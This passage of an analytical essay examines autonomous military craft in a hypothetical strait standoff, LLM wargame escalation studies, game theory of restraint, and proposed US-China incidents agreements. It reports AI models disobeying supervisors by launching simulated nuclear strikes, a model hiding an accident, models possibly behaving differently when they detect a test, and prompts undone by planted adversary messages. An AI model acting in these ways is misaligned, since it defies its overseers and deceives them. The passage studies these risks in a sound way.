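The summary of research barely helped, but making the model write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut violent acts by over 80 per cent. It also reduced nuclear acts to zero, from about six in the ten unmodified runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

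The data support a narrower claim. The study tested one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have had a very low escalation score. Even with the best prompt, escalation scores rose over the 14 days, reaching 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without it. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer even more likely, which is safe only if that answer is peaceful.

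Clear goals can have a large effect on whether models escalate. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), models played the leaders of two invented countries that both wanted the same province. The leaders described their plans in their own words instead of choosing from a list of actions, and another model wrote what happened over the next year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders had instructions to avoid war "at all costs", in 4 of 20 when only one did, and in 14 of 20 when both had instructions to pursue their national goals even if that meant war.

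Lamparth and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference when they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. The results may differ because Hogan and Brennen told each leader what to achieve, while Lamparth and colleagues only described the players' personalities. The two peaceful leaders also may not have caused the single war between them, because the model that wrote the outcomes had instructions to include unexpected consequences.

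Blue's order is harder to follow than "avoid war at all costs", because it also tells the ship to defend a claim. Models sometimes break even clear orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger. Written instructions only change how likely a model is to choose an act, whereas a hard-coded filter can block the act.

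### The same question, five times

The newest large test found less escalation than the simulated nuclear crises did, but it also found another problem. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about nuclear policy, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the 151 scenarios were about escalation. In these, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

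Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures are closer to Payne's than they look. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would have at least one nuclear strike. Counting games rather than choices therefore explains a good part of the gap. Payne's scoring rules and alarming briefings probably explain much of the rest.

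Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions on escalation. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Two identical ships running such a model could respond differently to the same encounter, which would make it hard for Red to learn Blue's limits. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other.

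The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which tested older models on wider questions of foreign policy, found that they often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than the United States and Britain. The two tests differ too much to reveal a trend. Some of the differences in advice between countries may be appropriate, because states have different nuclear policies. But because of these differences, a test with invented countries may not show how a model will behave when it reads real names.

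### From a game to a ship

A model that recognises that it is in a game might take risks it would avoid in a real situation, or behave unusually well because it detects a safety test. Rivera and colleagues did not mention a simulation and told the models that their actions would have real consequences. When Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only acting out a role, the results did not change. That is mildly reassuring about two old models, but it is little evidence about newer ones, which may be better at spotting a test.

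Sensitivity to wording is a more serious objection. If 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, then each score describes the model only under a particular set of instructions. Supporters of military use can take this as good news, since the wording is easy to improve, but a careless edit or a message planted by an adversary could undo the improvement.

Developers have replaced many of the models in these experiments, and results for one version may not hold for the next. GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models that Rivera and colleagues tested, while its successor, GPT-4, was among the least. GPT-5.2 is several generations newer, yet it stopped showing restraint under a deadline. Newer models may well be safer, but their makers and buyers would have to test them to find out.

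A single game can prove that a failure is possible, such as a model hiding an accident. Repeated games that differ in one respect can show what makes the failure more or less common in that setting, but not how often a fielded system would fail, because that system would have its own instructions, data, filters and human supervisors. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each fielded system separately. Neither their study nor Payne's had human answers to compare with the models' answers, so neither can show whether people would have done better.

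Blue's designers would need a much more specific test. They would run the ship's actual software through thousands of encounters, with jamming, faulty sensors, deadlines and a Red aircraft programmed to provoke it, and count how often the ship broke its orders.

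## Does a restrained machine invite attack?

Blue's ship holds its fire until an approaching drone is 300 metres away. Critics of such rules object that a rival can exploit this restraint.

The objection rests on Red's ability to learn the rule. Shugart's study for CNAS uses the term "stimulative intelligence" for deliberately provoking an uncrewed system and recording its response. The response reveals how an autonomous craft is programmed, or how the operators of a remote-controlled one are trained. Red could discover the 300-metre limit by sacrificing one camera drone. If all of Blue's ships run the same software, what Red learns from one ship applies to the whole fleet, whereas crews differ from ship to ship.

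A drone could then hover at 301 metres and film the ship all day. After a few weeks, Red could replace the camera drone with an attack drone that can reach the ship in three seconds. According to the objection, Red gains both the film and the position without suffering any consequences.

Red can almost certainly learn the rule by probing, or by reading it if it is published, and then stay outside the limit. Red can still face consequences, because Blue can protest, publish its own recordings, send a crewed ship, or park a drone next to Red's. Crewed ships also face harassment short of attack, as the Impeccable did off China. A restrained machine will probably attract more probing than one that shoots early. Whether it also attracts an attack depends on what Red would gain by firing first.

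### If both sides wait to be shot at

In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre discuss a shoot-second rule, which lets an autonomous system fire only after someone has fired at it. A government could announce the rule by itself and warn that its ship will fire back. They compare this to declaring that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. If every country adopted the rule, they write, the result could be stable.

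A simple model shows when it would be. Suppose Blue's ship and Red's aircraft fight a duel that only one survives. Each side gains 4 points for destroying the other's craft and loses 10 for losing its own. If both fire at once, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −3 on average. If only one fires first, it wins with probability w, so its average payoff is

4w − 10(1 − w) = 14w − 10.

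Nobody gains or loses if both wait.

| Chance that the first to fire wins | Payoff for firing at a craft that waits | Payoff for waiting and being fired at | Firing first pays if the chance that the other is about to fire exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.0 | Never |
| 60% | −1.6 | −4.4 | 53% |
| 70% | −0.2 | −5.8 | 7% |
| 90% | +2.6 | −8.6 | Always pays |

Mutual restraint is stable as long as firing at a waiting craft has a negative expected value, which here means w is below 10/14, or about 71 per cent. But restraint becomes fragile well before w reaches that level. When w is 60 per cent, Blue should wait unless it thinks Red is more likely than not to fire. When w is 70 per cent, firing first is the better choice for Blue if it sees even a 7 per cent chance that Red will fire, although neither side would gain from attacking a rival it trusted to wait.

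Retaliation by other forces can restore stability. If the rest of Red's forces would make whoever fired first lose a further 5 points, attacking at 90 per cent would score −2.4 instead of +2.6. A shoot-second rule is therefore safer for a single ship backed by a fleet than for the whole fleet. Shugart notes that China's missiles would be much more effective if they caught American aircraft on the ground and ships in port, so a fleet that waits for the first salvo may have little left to retaliate with.

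The rule also needs to define being fired at. The Russian fighters that brought down the Reaper over the Black Sea dumped fuel on it and collided with it, but they never fired. A literal shoot-second rule would not have allowed the drone to respond, and a rival could ram drones that followed it one after another.

### Cheap to lose, cheap to attack with

Restraint is less risky with expendable machines, because if one waits too long, only the machine is lost. Shugart also thinks uncrewed systems could be a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, letting a government act without risking lives.

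The opposing argument is that a rival will attack more readily if it expects a mild response. Players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames responded mildly to the loss of drones, and in RAND's game the first ship that China sank was uncrewed.

The duel suggests that the relative value of the two sides' craft matters most. If Red attacks with a drone worth 1 point instead of 10, and destroying Blue's ship is still worth 4, firing first is worthwhile whenever Red has more than a 20 per cent chance of winning. If the value of destroying Blue's craft also falls tenfold, to 0.4, the break-even point returns to 71 per cent. Restraint is therefore most at risk when a low-value machine meets a high-value one. Blue could reduce Red's incentive to attack by keeping its valuable ships back and patrolling the strait with low-value craft.

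### One mistake, fifty days of retaliation

Blue and Red will meet many times, so each can reward or punish the other's last move. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the strait, cooperating could mean keeping clear and defecting could mean harassing the other craft.

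Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It punishes harassment at once, but it handles mistakes badly. Suppose the two craft meet once a day and a fault makes Blue's ship harass Red's aircraft on the second day.

| Day | Strict tit-for-tat (Blue / Red) | Contrite tit-for-tat (Blue / Red) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear / clear | Clear / clear |
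| 2 | **Harass by mistake** / clear | **Harass by mistake** / clear |
| 3 | Clear / harass | Clear / harass |
| 4 | Harass / clear | Clear / clear |
| 5 | Clear / harass | Clear / clear |

With the strict version, Red punishes the mistake on day 3, Blue punishes the punishment on day 4, and so on. Each side's average falls from 3 points to 2.5. Only another mistake can break the pattern. If each side errs on 1 per cent of its moves, the next mistake comes after about 50 days on average, and half the time it starts a worse run of days on which both sides harass each other. Over the long run, two strict players average 2.25 points.

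The contrite version tracks who is in the wrong. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing and accepts one punishment without retaliating. The punisher stays in good standing, so the feud is over by day 4. The generous version forgives at random. Boerlijst and colleagues describe one that ignores a third of defections, so a feud ends after two retaliations on average.

Both remedies could punish an exploiter only lightly, so the next table shows the long-run average when each version meets a rival that harasses every day or every other day.

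| Version | Own / rival's points, harassed daily | Own / rival's points, harassed every other day |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 / 1 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Contrite | 1 / 1 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Generous (forgives a third) | 0.67 / 2.33 | 2.17 / 3 |

A contrite player loses no extra points against either exploiter. A generous player loses a third of its points against the rival that harasses every day, though that rival still earns less than the 3 points it would get by cooperating. The rival that harasses every other day earns exactly 3, so with these payoffs, it would earn more than by cooperating if the player forgave more than a third of the harassment.

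Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared such strategies in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. Once the others had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. When Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations with a slightly higher temptation to defect, 79 of 100 populations that started with only constant defectors ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a rule that corrects errors without randomness and still resists repeated exploitation.

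These results depend on the kind of mistake. Contrition works when a player knows it has done something wrong. If Blue's sensor wrongly reports harassment, Blue retaliates without knowing it has made a mistake, Red sees an unprovoked attack, and two contrite players feud just as strict ones do. Boyd and Mathew (2021) call these perception errors and consider them the harder problem, because the partners disagree about what happened. Governments can get stuck in the same way. According to *Don't Look Back in Anger*, neither side will apologise when each believes the other owes the apology.

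A contrite machine also has to survive its punishment. Blue's ship can carry on as before after a day of harassment, but not after a missile strike. Contrition therefore suits close passes and jamming much better than gunfire, unless Blue is willing to lose the ship.

### Why submarines stopped obeying prize law

A rule can also fail because obeying it becomes too dangerous. From the 12th century, European states developed prize law, which governed the capture of ships in wartime. It covered which ships a captain could attack, how they had to identify themselves, and what had to happen to their crews. Horowitz and Scharre consider it a useful precedent for autonomous systems because captains acted for long periods without orders.

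Submarines made the rules hard to follow. A surface warship could stop a merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had to surface to do the same, which left it vulnerable. In the First World War, Britain armed merchant ships, and some of these ships could outshoot an early German submarine. It also sent out Q-ships, which looked like merchant ships but carried hidden guns. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* concludes that these measures made obeying the rules "extremely hazardous" for German crews.

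For a while, the threat of war with the United States kept the rules in force. On 24 April 1916, after another such threat, the German government ordered its navy to follow prize law. The fleet's commander, Reinhard Scheer, recalled the submarines in disgust. They had sunk 143 ships in March and April for the loss of four of their own, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law*. By the end of the year the war on land was deadlocked, and in February 1917 Germany returned to unrestricted attacks, which helped bring the United States into the war that April, according to Scientific American's *The Rules of War, 1916*. Abbatiello writes in *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* that the campaign nearly choked the British economy before convoys made the submarines ineffective.

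Governments later tried to restore the old rule unchanged. A naval treaty of 1930, which *cruiser rule* (2012) quotes, again required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. Germany and the United States still waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War.

The rules collapsed partly because obeying them was dangerous and partly because Germany expected to win the war by breaking them. The Q-ships still show how a rival can exploit restraint until the other side gives it up. If Red hid explosives in a few of its camera drones, Blue would soon let its ships fire at the harmless ones too. Blue's designers can prepare for this by making the rules safer to obey, for example with decoys and armour that let the ship survive a hit from a drone it has allowed too close.

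### Rules that punish whoever breaks them

Some rules of war have lasted better because breaking them hurts the side that does it. Horowitz and Scharre cite the rules against perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack, and against giving "no quarter", or refusing to accept surrender. If an army kills people who surrender, its enemies learn to fight to the death, and if it fakes surrender, they learn to ignore white flags even when its soldiers really want to surrender.

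The "out of control" light could work in this way. If Red fakes it once, Blue will stop believing it and may shoot down the next Red drone that really has malfunctioned. The punishment is weaker than it is for soldiers, though, because Red loses only a drone and may consider one successful trick worth that loss.

A minimum distance between crewed aircraft is partly self-enforcing, because a pilot who comes too close may die in a collision. Most of that incentive disappears when no pilot is aboard, so rules copied from crewed aircraft will need more outside enforcement when they apply to expendable machines.

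### Do automatic threats deter better?

A shoot-second rule deters an attack only if the rival expects return fire. Automating the response might help, because an attacker could no longer hope that a frightened government would hold back. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments on nuclear threats in Britain.

Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of the threat, Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

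In the first experiment, 800 members of the public rated the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying Russia in that case, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. People still found automated threats more credible, but the effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

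The third experiment tested 117 members of Parliament. They were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying a threat when it was automated, but they thought a launch about equally likely with automation (39.1 per cent) and without it (38.5 per cent). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify backing down.

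Survey respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed the main obstacle to such a threat. In their earlier report, Horowitz and Scharre had used a machine that would start a war with no way to stop it as an example of a claim nobody would believe. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that governments would have a reason to bluff and that rivals could hardly check the software. It calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and advises NATO against automating its own nuclear launches.

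Return fire from a drone is a much smaller threat than a nuclear launch, and Blue could demonstrate it in an exercise. The experiments therefore give only weak support for automatic return fire. They also leave out its main drawback, which is that nobody can call it off after a false alarm.

### Random, secret or graded responses

Blue could make its limits harder to exploit by randomizing them. For example, the ship could send a drone to escort any Red craft that comes too close, and pick the trigger distance at random between 1,500 and 2,500 metres in each encounter. A Red aircraft at 2,001 metres would then get an escort about half the time, and Red would no longer have an obvious limit to stay just outside. Red could still work out the range after enough visits. Randomness is also acceptable only for mild responses, because a ship that fires only sometimes at an aircraft 2,001 metres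 away would look broken or treacherous.

Keeping the limits secret would make probing harder, but it would also defeat the purpose of a shared rule. Red's designers cannot program an aircraft to respect a limit they don't know, so even a cautious Red might cross it by mistake. Secrecy may weaken deterrence too. In the first experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, 35 per cent of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied its vague warning, and 56 per cent thought so after the explicit threats. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made people more hostile to it and more willing to spend on defence. Blue could publish its distances and responses while keeping its sensors' range and its gun's accuracy secret. Red could then learn little about the rule from provoking Blue beyond what Blue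 had already published.

Graded responses most directly address the claim that Red faces no consequences. When a drone settles at 301 metres, the ship could show its lights and start recording. After ten minutes, it could place a drone of its own in front of Red's camera. If Red's drone returned the next day, Blue could publish the recording and send a crewed ship. Each step makes the visit less useful or more damaging to Red without Blue firing a shot, and Blue can stop as soon as the drone leaves. Red will learn this sequence too, but Blue's drone would still block its view of the ship.

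## Could an incidents agreement cover autonomous systems?

Blue can publish limits for its own ship on its own, but it needs an agreement to limit Red's aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre proposed one in their 2021 report for CNAS. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement", partly modelled on INCSEA, would set rules for autonomous systems that meet a rival's forces. It would aim to prevent accidental escalation and clarify how much human intention lies behind a machine's behaviour. INCSEA's negotiators could mostly ignore whether a human intended a ship's actions, because somebody on the bridge had ordered them.

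| Measure | How it would work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Machines follow agreed rules when they meet | A side may gain by breaking them, and US-China incidents continued despite earlier agreements |
| Notice | Each side announces that it may send autonomous systems to a disputed area | It tells a rival where to look |
| Consultation and a hotline | Officers settle questions, in real time if necessary | It fails if nobody answers |
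| Markings | Paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts show how autonomous a machine is | A side can lie, and degrees of autonomy are hard to define |
| Closed areas | Autonomous systems stay out of places such as demilitarised zones and airliner routes | The most dangerous areas are the ones whose ownership the sides dispute |

The drawbacks of notice and the hotline are inferences, and the others are Horowitz and Scharre's own.

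Markings that identify a craft as autonomous are hard to make reliable. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, and the other pilot can believe what he sees. An observer can't tell whether a light that means "autonomous" is accurate, and many machines change modes during a mission. Horowitz and Scharre point out that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a rival watching from outside would do worse. They warn that a signal the other side trusts but misreads could be more dangerous than no signal. One alternative they suggest is to reserve certain types of craft for certain behaviour, much as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. Even an accurate marking could backfire, because Red may feel freer to ram a ship once it knows that nobody is aboard.

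The disputes that make closed areas necessary also make them hard to agree on. If Blue withdrew its autonomous ships from the strait, Red could present this as a sign that Blue doubted its own claim. Horowitz and Scharre expect closed areas to work best where both governments already accept that a dispute exists and have other measures to keep their forces apart. Their candidates include other countries' exclusive economic zones. Including these would please China, but it would come close to the concession that Pedrozo feared China would demand.

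Some Chinese officers have shown interest in the general idea. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited INCSEA as an example.

### What the existing rules leave out

Most of the rules such an agreement could build on assume a crew. Shugart finds that the 2014 US-China memorandum on encounters appears to exclude uncrewed warships because of how it defines its terms, and that CUES excludes them too. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and disciplined crew. The US Navy's 2022 legal handbook describes uncrewed craft as able to "operate independently as a ship", according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. That gives them a claim to sail freely but does not make them warships.

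Changing the definitions would not be enough. Under the memorandum, commanders should avoid shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but it has no guidance on the equivalent acts against an uncrewed ship, which are blinding its cameras, jamming its control link and interfering with its systems. It does forbid boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent, but that protection may not cover a drone that doesn't count as a military vessel. The radio procedures depend on someone answering on the usual frequencies. The rules for aircraft are ambiguous when one aircraft is uncrewed and offer little guidance when both are.

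COLREGS has the most gaps. Breaking Defense notes that existing rules call for precautions a ship without a crew cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty at all hours. Shugart adds that the regulations need new terms, lights, shapes, sound signals and distress signals. They also need to settle which duties of a ship's master pass to a remote operator. INCSEA has a similar gap, and Shugart thinks this is why it did not protect the Reaper over the Black Sea.

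CGSR (2025), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, doubts that maritime law alone can reliably deter uncrewed vessels from harassment that stops short of war. It also warns that an encounter "might unexpectedly ignite" if the provoking side misjudges how the other is willing to respond.

### Shugart's three stages

In a study for CNAS, Shugart first proposes that the United States declare, on its own, that its uncrewed ships and aircraft will follow the US-China memorandums and CUES. Ideally, nine other countries that have joined CUES, including Japan, Australia and the Philippines, would make matching statements. The United States would keep the right to suspend the rules at any time.

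In the next stage, American and Chinese officers would use their existing maritime talks to add a few words to the current agreements so that they explicitly cover uncrewed craft. Both governments would promise to follow international guidance as far as practicable while the UN's shipping and aviation agencies revise it. Either government could still suspend the arrangement.

The last stage is a fuller agreement with these provisions:

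- radio frequencies on which uncrewed craft can communicate with crewed ones
- no blinding of the sensors that uncrewed craft use to navigate and avoid collisions, and no interference with their control links
- uncrewed aircraft to fly in ways that minimise the hazard to other aircraft
- a way to announce that a machine is no longer under control
- areas where uncrewed craft may go only unarmed
- no nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines

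Shugart doubts that either government would accept permanent unarmed areas, so the agreement would let either side announce them when tensions rise. Either side could also exempt its uncrewed systems from everything except the nuclear ban, for as long as it wished. This makes the agreement much easier to sign, but either government could suspend the other rules just when an accident would matter most. If Blue suspended them, Red would also have good reason to think that Blue expected a fight.

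### Is it worth following rules that the other side ignores?

Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tried out the options in a tabletop exercise. According to Breaking Defense, which saw the study before publication in 2024, they set the game six years ahead in the South China Sea. In the scenario, the United States sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions. The United States and China also deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft, some under remote control and others run by AI.

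The experts who played it concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to sign, or signed and then cheated. Shugart gave three reasons. The United States would probably program its craft to follow the rules anyway, so it would give up little by adopting them. A public declaration would also let the United States and its partners frame the debate and put pressure on China. Finally, accidents could still happen if only one side followed the rules, but there would be fewer than if neither did, just as a careful driver and a reckless one have fewer accidents than two reckless drivers.

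The driving argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose each machine has a 2 per cent chance of making a dangerous mistake in an encounter, and any such mistake causes an accident. The chance of an accident is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 4.0%.

If Blue's rules cut its own error rate to 0.5 per cent and Red changes nothing, the chance of an accident falls from 4 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, a drop of over a third. But if Red sees that Blue's ships now behave predictably and starts flying closer, Red's error rate may rise. If it reaches 3.5 per cent, the chance of an accident is back to 4 per cent. The case for Blue acting alone therefore depends on Red not taking advantage, and a game played by experts whom Americans invited is weak evidence that Red wouldn't.

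Shugart also concludes from the exercises that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when both sides might want to use uncrewed craft aggressively because the stakes are lower without a crew aboard. That fits with the advice to adopt the rules early, since fewer accidents in quiet times mean fewer chances for a crisis to start. He sees a risk that an American declaration would make China more suspicious because the United States moved first. Negotiating can also use up trust, and if one side breaks a rule in a crisis, the other may treat the breach as a reason to escalate.

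There is little research on this question. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. The workshop was part of a project that Founders Pledge's fund had supported with $100,000. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

### What can a rival check from outside?

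An agreement is easier to trust if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. The next table sorts the facts about an uncrewed craft according to the lists in Shugart's study for CNAS.

| Subject | A rival can usually check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Position, speed and altitude | How many craft are in the area |
| Control | How the craft behaves in everyday encounters | Whether a person or a program is in control, and when it would use force |
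| Identity | Markings, lights and broadcasts | Which state owns it, or whether a contractor is running it |
| Weapons | Some weapons, by looking at the craft | Whether it carries a nuclear weapon |

Ships and aircraft commonly broadcast their identity and position. A rival can check the position with its own radar, but the identity is harder to confirm. The rival also can't know how the owner would react to losing the craft, because that depends on intentions that may change.

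Several of the proposed measures depend on facts that a rival cannot readily check. Red could announce ten small submarines and send fifteen. Blue can see a light that marks a craft as autonomous but cannot tell whether the craft really is. The ban on putting nuclear weapons on drones is the only provision that neither side could suspend, yet Shugart lists nuclear cargo among the things that are hard for a rival to check. An expert he interviewed said the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons is another obstacle. The ban may still be useful, because a government can have its own reasons for not putting a nuclear weapon on a drone.

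### Judging a machine by its behaviour

Horowitz and Scharre argue that hidden code is less of a problem for rules of conduct than for arms control, because other countries can see from a drone's behavior whether it follows the rules. Their argument is convincing for everyday encounters. Red needs only a radar and a clock to check whether Blue's ship kept its distance and showed its lights on time, and it can repeat the check at every meeting.

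The argument is much weaker for rare, extreme situations. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in a crisis, with jamming and weapons ready. After 3,000 encounters, Red would have seen Blue's ships in about three crises. Even if they kept the rules each time, ships that broke the rules in 63 per cent of crises would have a 5 per cent chance of producing the same record (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To show by the same standard that Blue's ships break the rules in less than 5 per cent of crises, Red would have to observe 59 crises without a breach, which would take about 59,000 encounters.

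Blue can also change the software overnight. If Blue updates its ships once a month and Red meets them 100 times a month, Blue will replace about nine in ten versions before Red has seen them in a crisis. A program with a secret wartime setting could change its behavior without an update.

Human crews pose some of the same problem. A Soviet captain with a perfect record could have received new orders by radio, and INCSEA gave neither navy a right to inspect the other's rules of engagement. The agreement still seems to have reduced dangerous behaviour, which suggests that watching conduct is enough to prevent many everyday accidents. But a fleet of machines could switch to new rules all at once with no outward sign, whereas a captain had to read a new order and decide how to carry it out, and might have questioned it.

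Blue could make a secret change easier to detect afterwards. A hash function turns a computer file into a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Blue could give Red the string for the small filter program that enforces its rules, and promise to reveal the program after a serious incident. Red could then check that Blue had not rewritten the program to fit its account of the incident. Red still couldn't be sure that the ship had been running that program.

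Red's officers could also test one of Blue's ships in a staged encounter, with jamming and close passes at an agreed place. This would be stimulative intelligence carried out with Blue's permission. Blue would give away little if it had already published its limits, but the test would cover only the software version on board that day.

China's attitude to verification makes some of these methods unlikely. According to Shugart's study, China tends to think that inspections favour the stronger side. Some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms-control verification to gain an opening into Soviet society. China also tends to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments often hope that verification will create trust. It prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones. Rules of conduct at sea avoid part of this conflict because a navy can watch another navy's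 ships without sending inspectors. China would find a staged test harder to accept.

### Replacing the captain

INCSEA's rules relied on habits and fears that machines do not have. Two captains in 1972 had roughly the same idea of a safe pass, but two programs share only what their designers have agreed on. If Blue's program treats a turn of 10 degrees as a clear signal and Red's ignores turns under 20 degrees, both could follow COLREGS and still misread each other. The navies could find many such mismatches by running both programs in a shared simulator, as sealed files that neither side can read. They would probably submit only the collision-avoidance code, since neither would want to let the other study a weapon's software.

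Fear for one's own life, which restrains human crews, is harder to replace. Suppose a close pass is worth 1 point to Red and carries a 2 per cent risk of a collision that destroys a Red drone worth 10 points. Red's expected loss is only 0.2 points a pass, so Red keeps doing it. Blue and Red could agree that whoever causes a collision pays compensation, but the payment would have to exceed 40 points to deter Red. They would also have to agree on who caused the collision. A formula like the one for self-driving cars could help them decide, if both sides had accepted it beforehand.

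Captains could also talk by radio. Shugart's shared frequencies would let an uncrewed ship exchange messages with a crewed one, and a short list of standard messages, like the signals in CUES, would be easy to program. The most useful messages are ones the other side can soon confirm. A ship can use radar to check "I am turning right" within seconds, but it has no way to confirm "I will not fire". Ships in the strait also need signals that work despite jamming, such as lights.

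A navy could discipline a captain who caused an incident. For an uncrewed ship, each state could name an officer ashore who answers for its conduct, but punishing that officer would not change the ship's program. Correcting the program would change how the ship behaves, and may work more consistently than giving captains a new order, which each might apply differently. Every ship would receive the same correction, so a faulty one would affect them all.

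People could still hold the annual reviews, but would need to hold them more often if the software changes every month. Both sides could bring recordings, which are better evidence than two captains' memories. They could protect secrets about their sensors by sharing only times, positions and signals, and withholding the raw data. Personal trust like that between Weinel and Alekseyev would be just as useful as before, because someone has to decide whether to believe the other side when it blames a software fault.

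### Where governments stood in December 2026

No agreement yet sets rules for meetings between two countries' autonomous systems. The United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It is a set of non-binding principles, mostly about how states should develop, test and supervise their own systems. In March 2024, representatives of more than 50 countries met to work out how to apply it, according to Breaking Defense. China and Russia had not endorsed it by then.

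In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested such a commitment in 2021. They thought its drawback was that a state would give up the option of automatic retaliation, which might deter a surprise attack on its leaders. The statement doesn't cover conventional weapons, so it would not apply to the two machines in the strait.

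The United States and China went further in September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The Chinese statement gave few details. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Shortly before the leaders' next meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries were to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct way to warn of serious AI incidents. That sounds more like a plan for failures of powerful AI models than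 for drones at sea, so the military memorandum looks more relevant to Blue and Red.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the planned dialogue.

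The effect of Bessent's statement depends on what "involved" means. It could require a person to approve every shot, which would bar Blue's ship from defending itself while its radio is jammed. It could also require only that a person choose the ship's mission and write its rules, which would change very little.

Merchant shipping may get usable rules first. In early 2024 the IMO planned to issue voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028, according to Shugart's study for CNAS. The agency later moved its targets to 2026 and 2032. The rules are for cargo ships, so they would not bind navies, though navies could borrow from them.

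### Two more years of talks in Geneva

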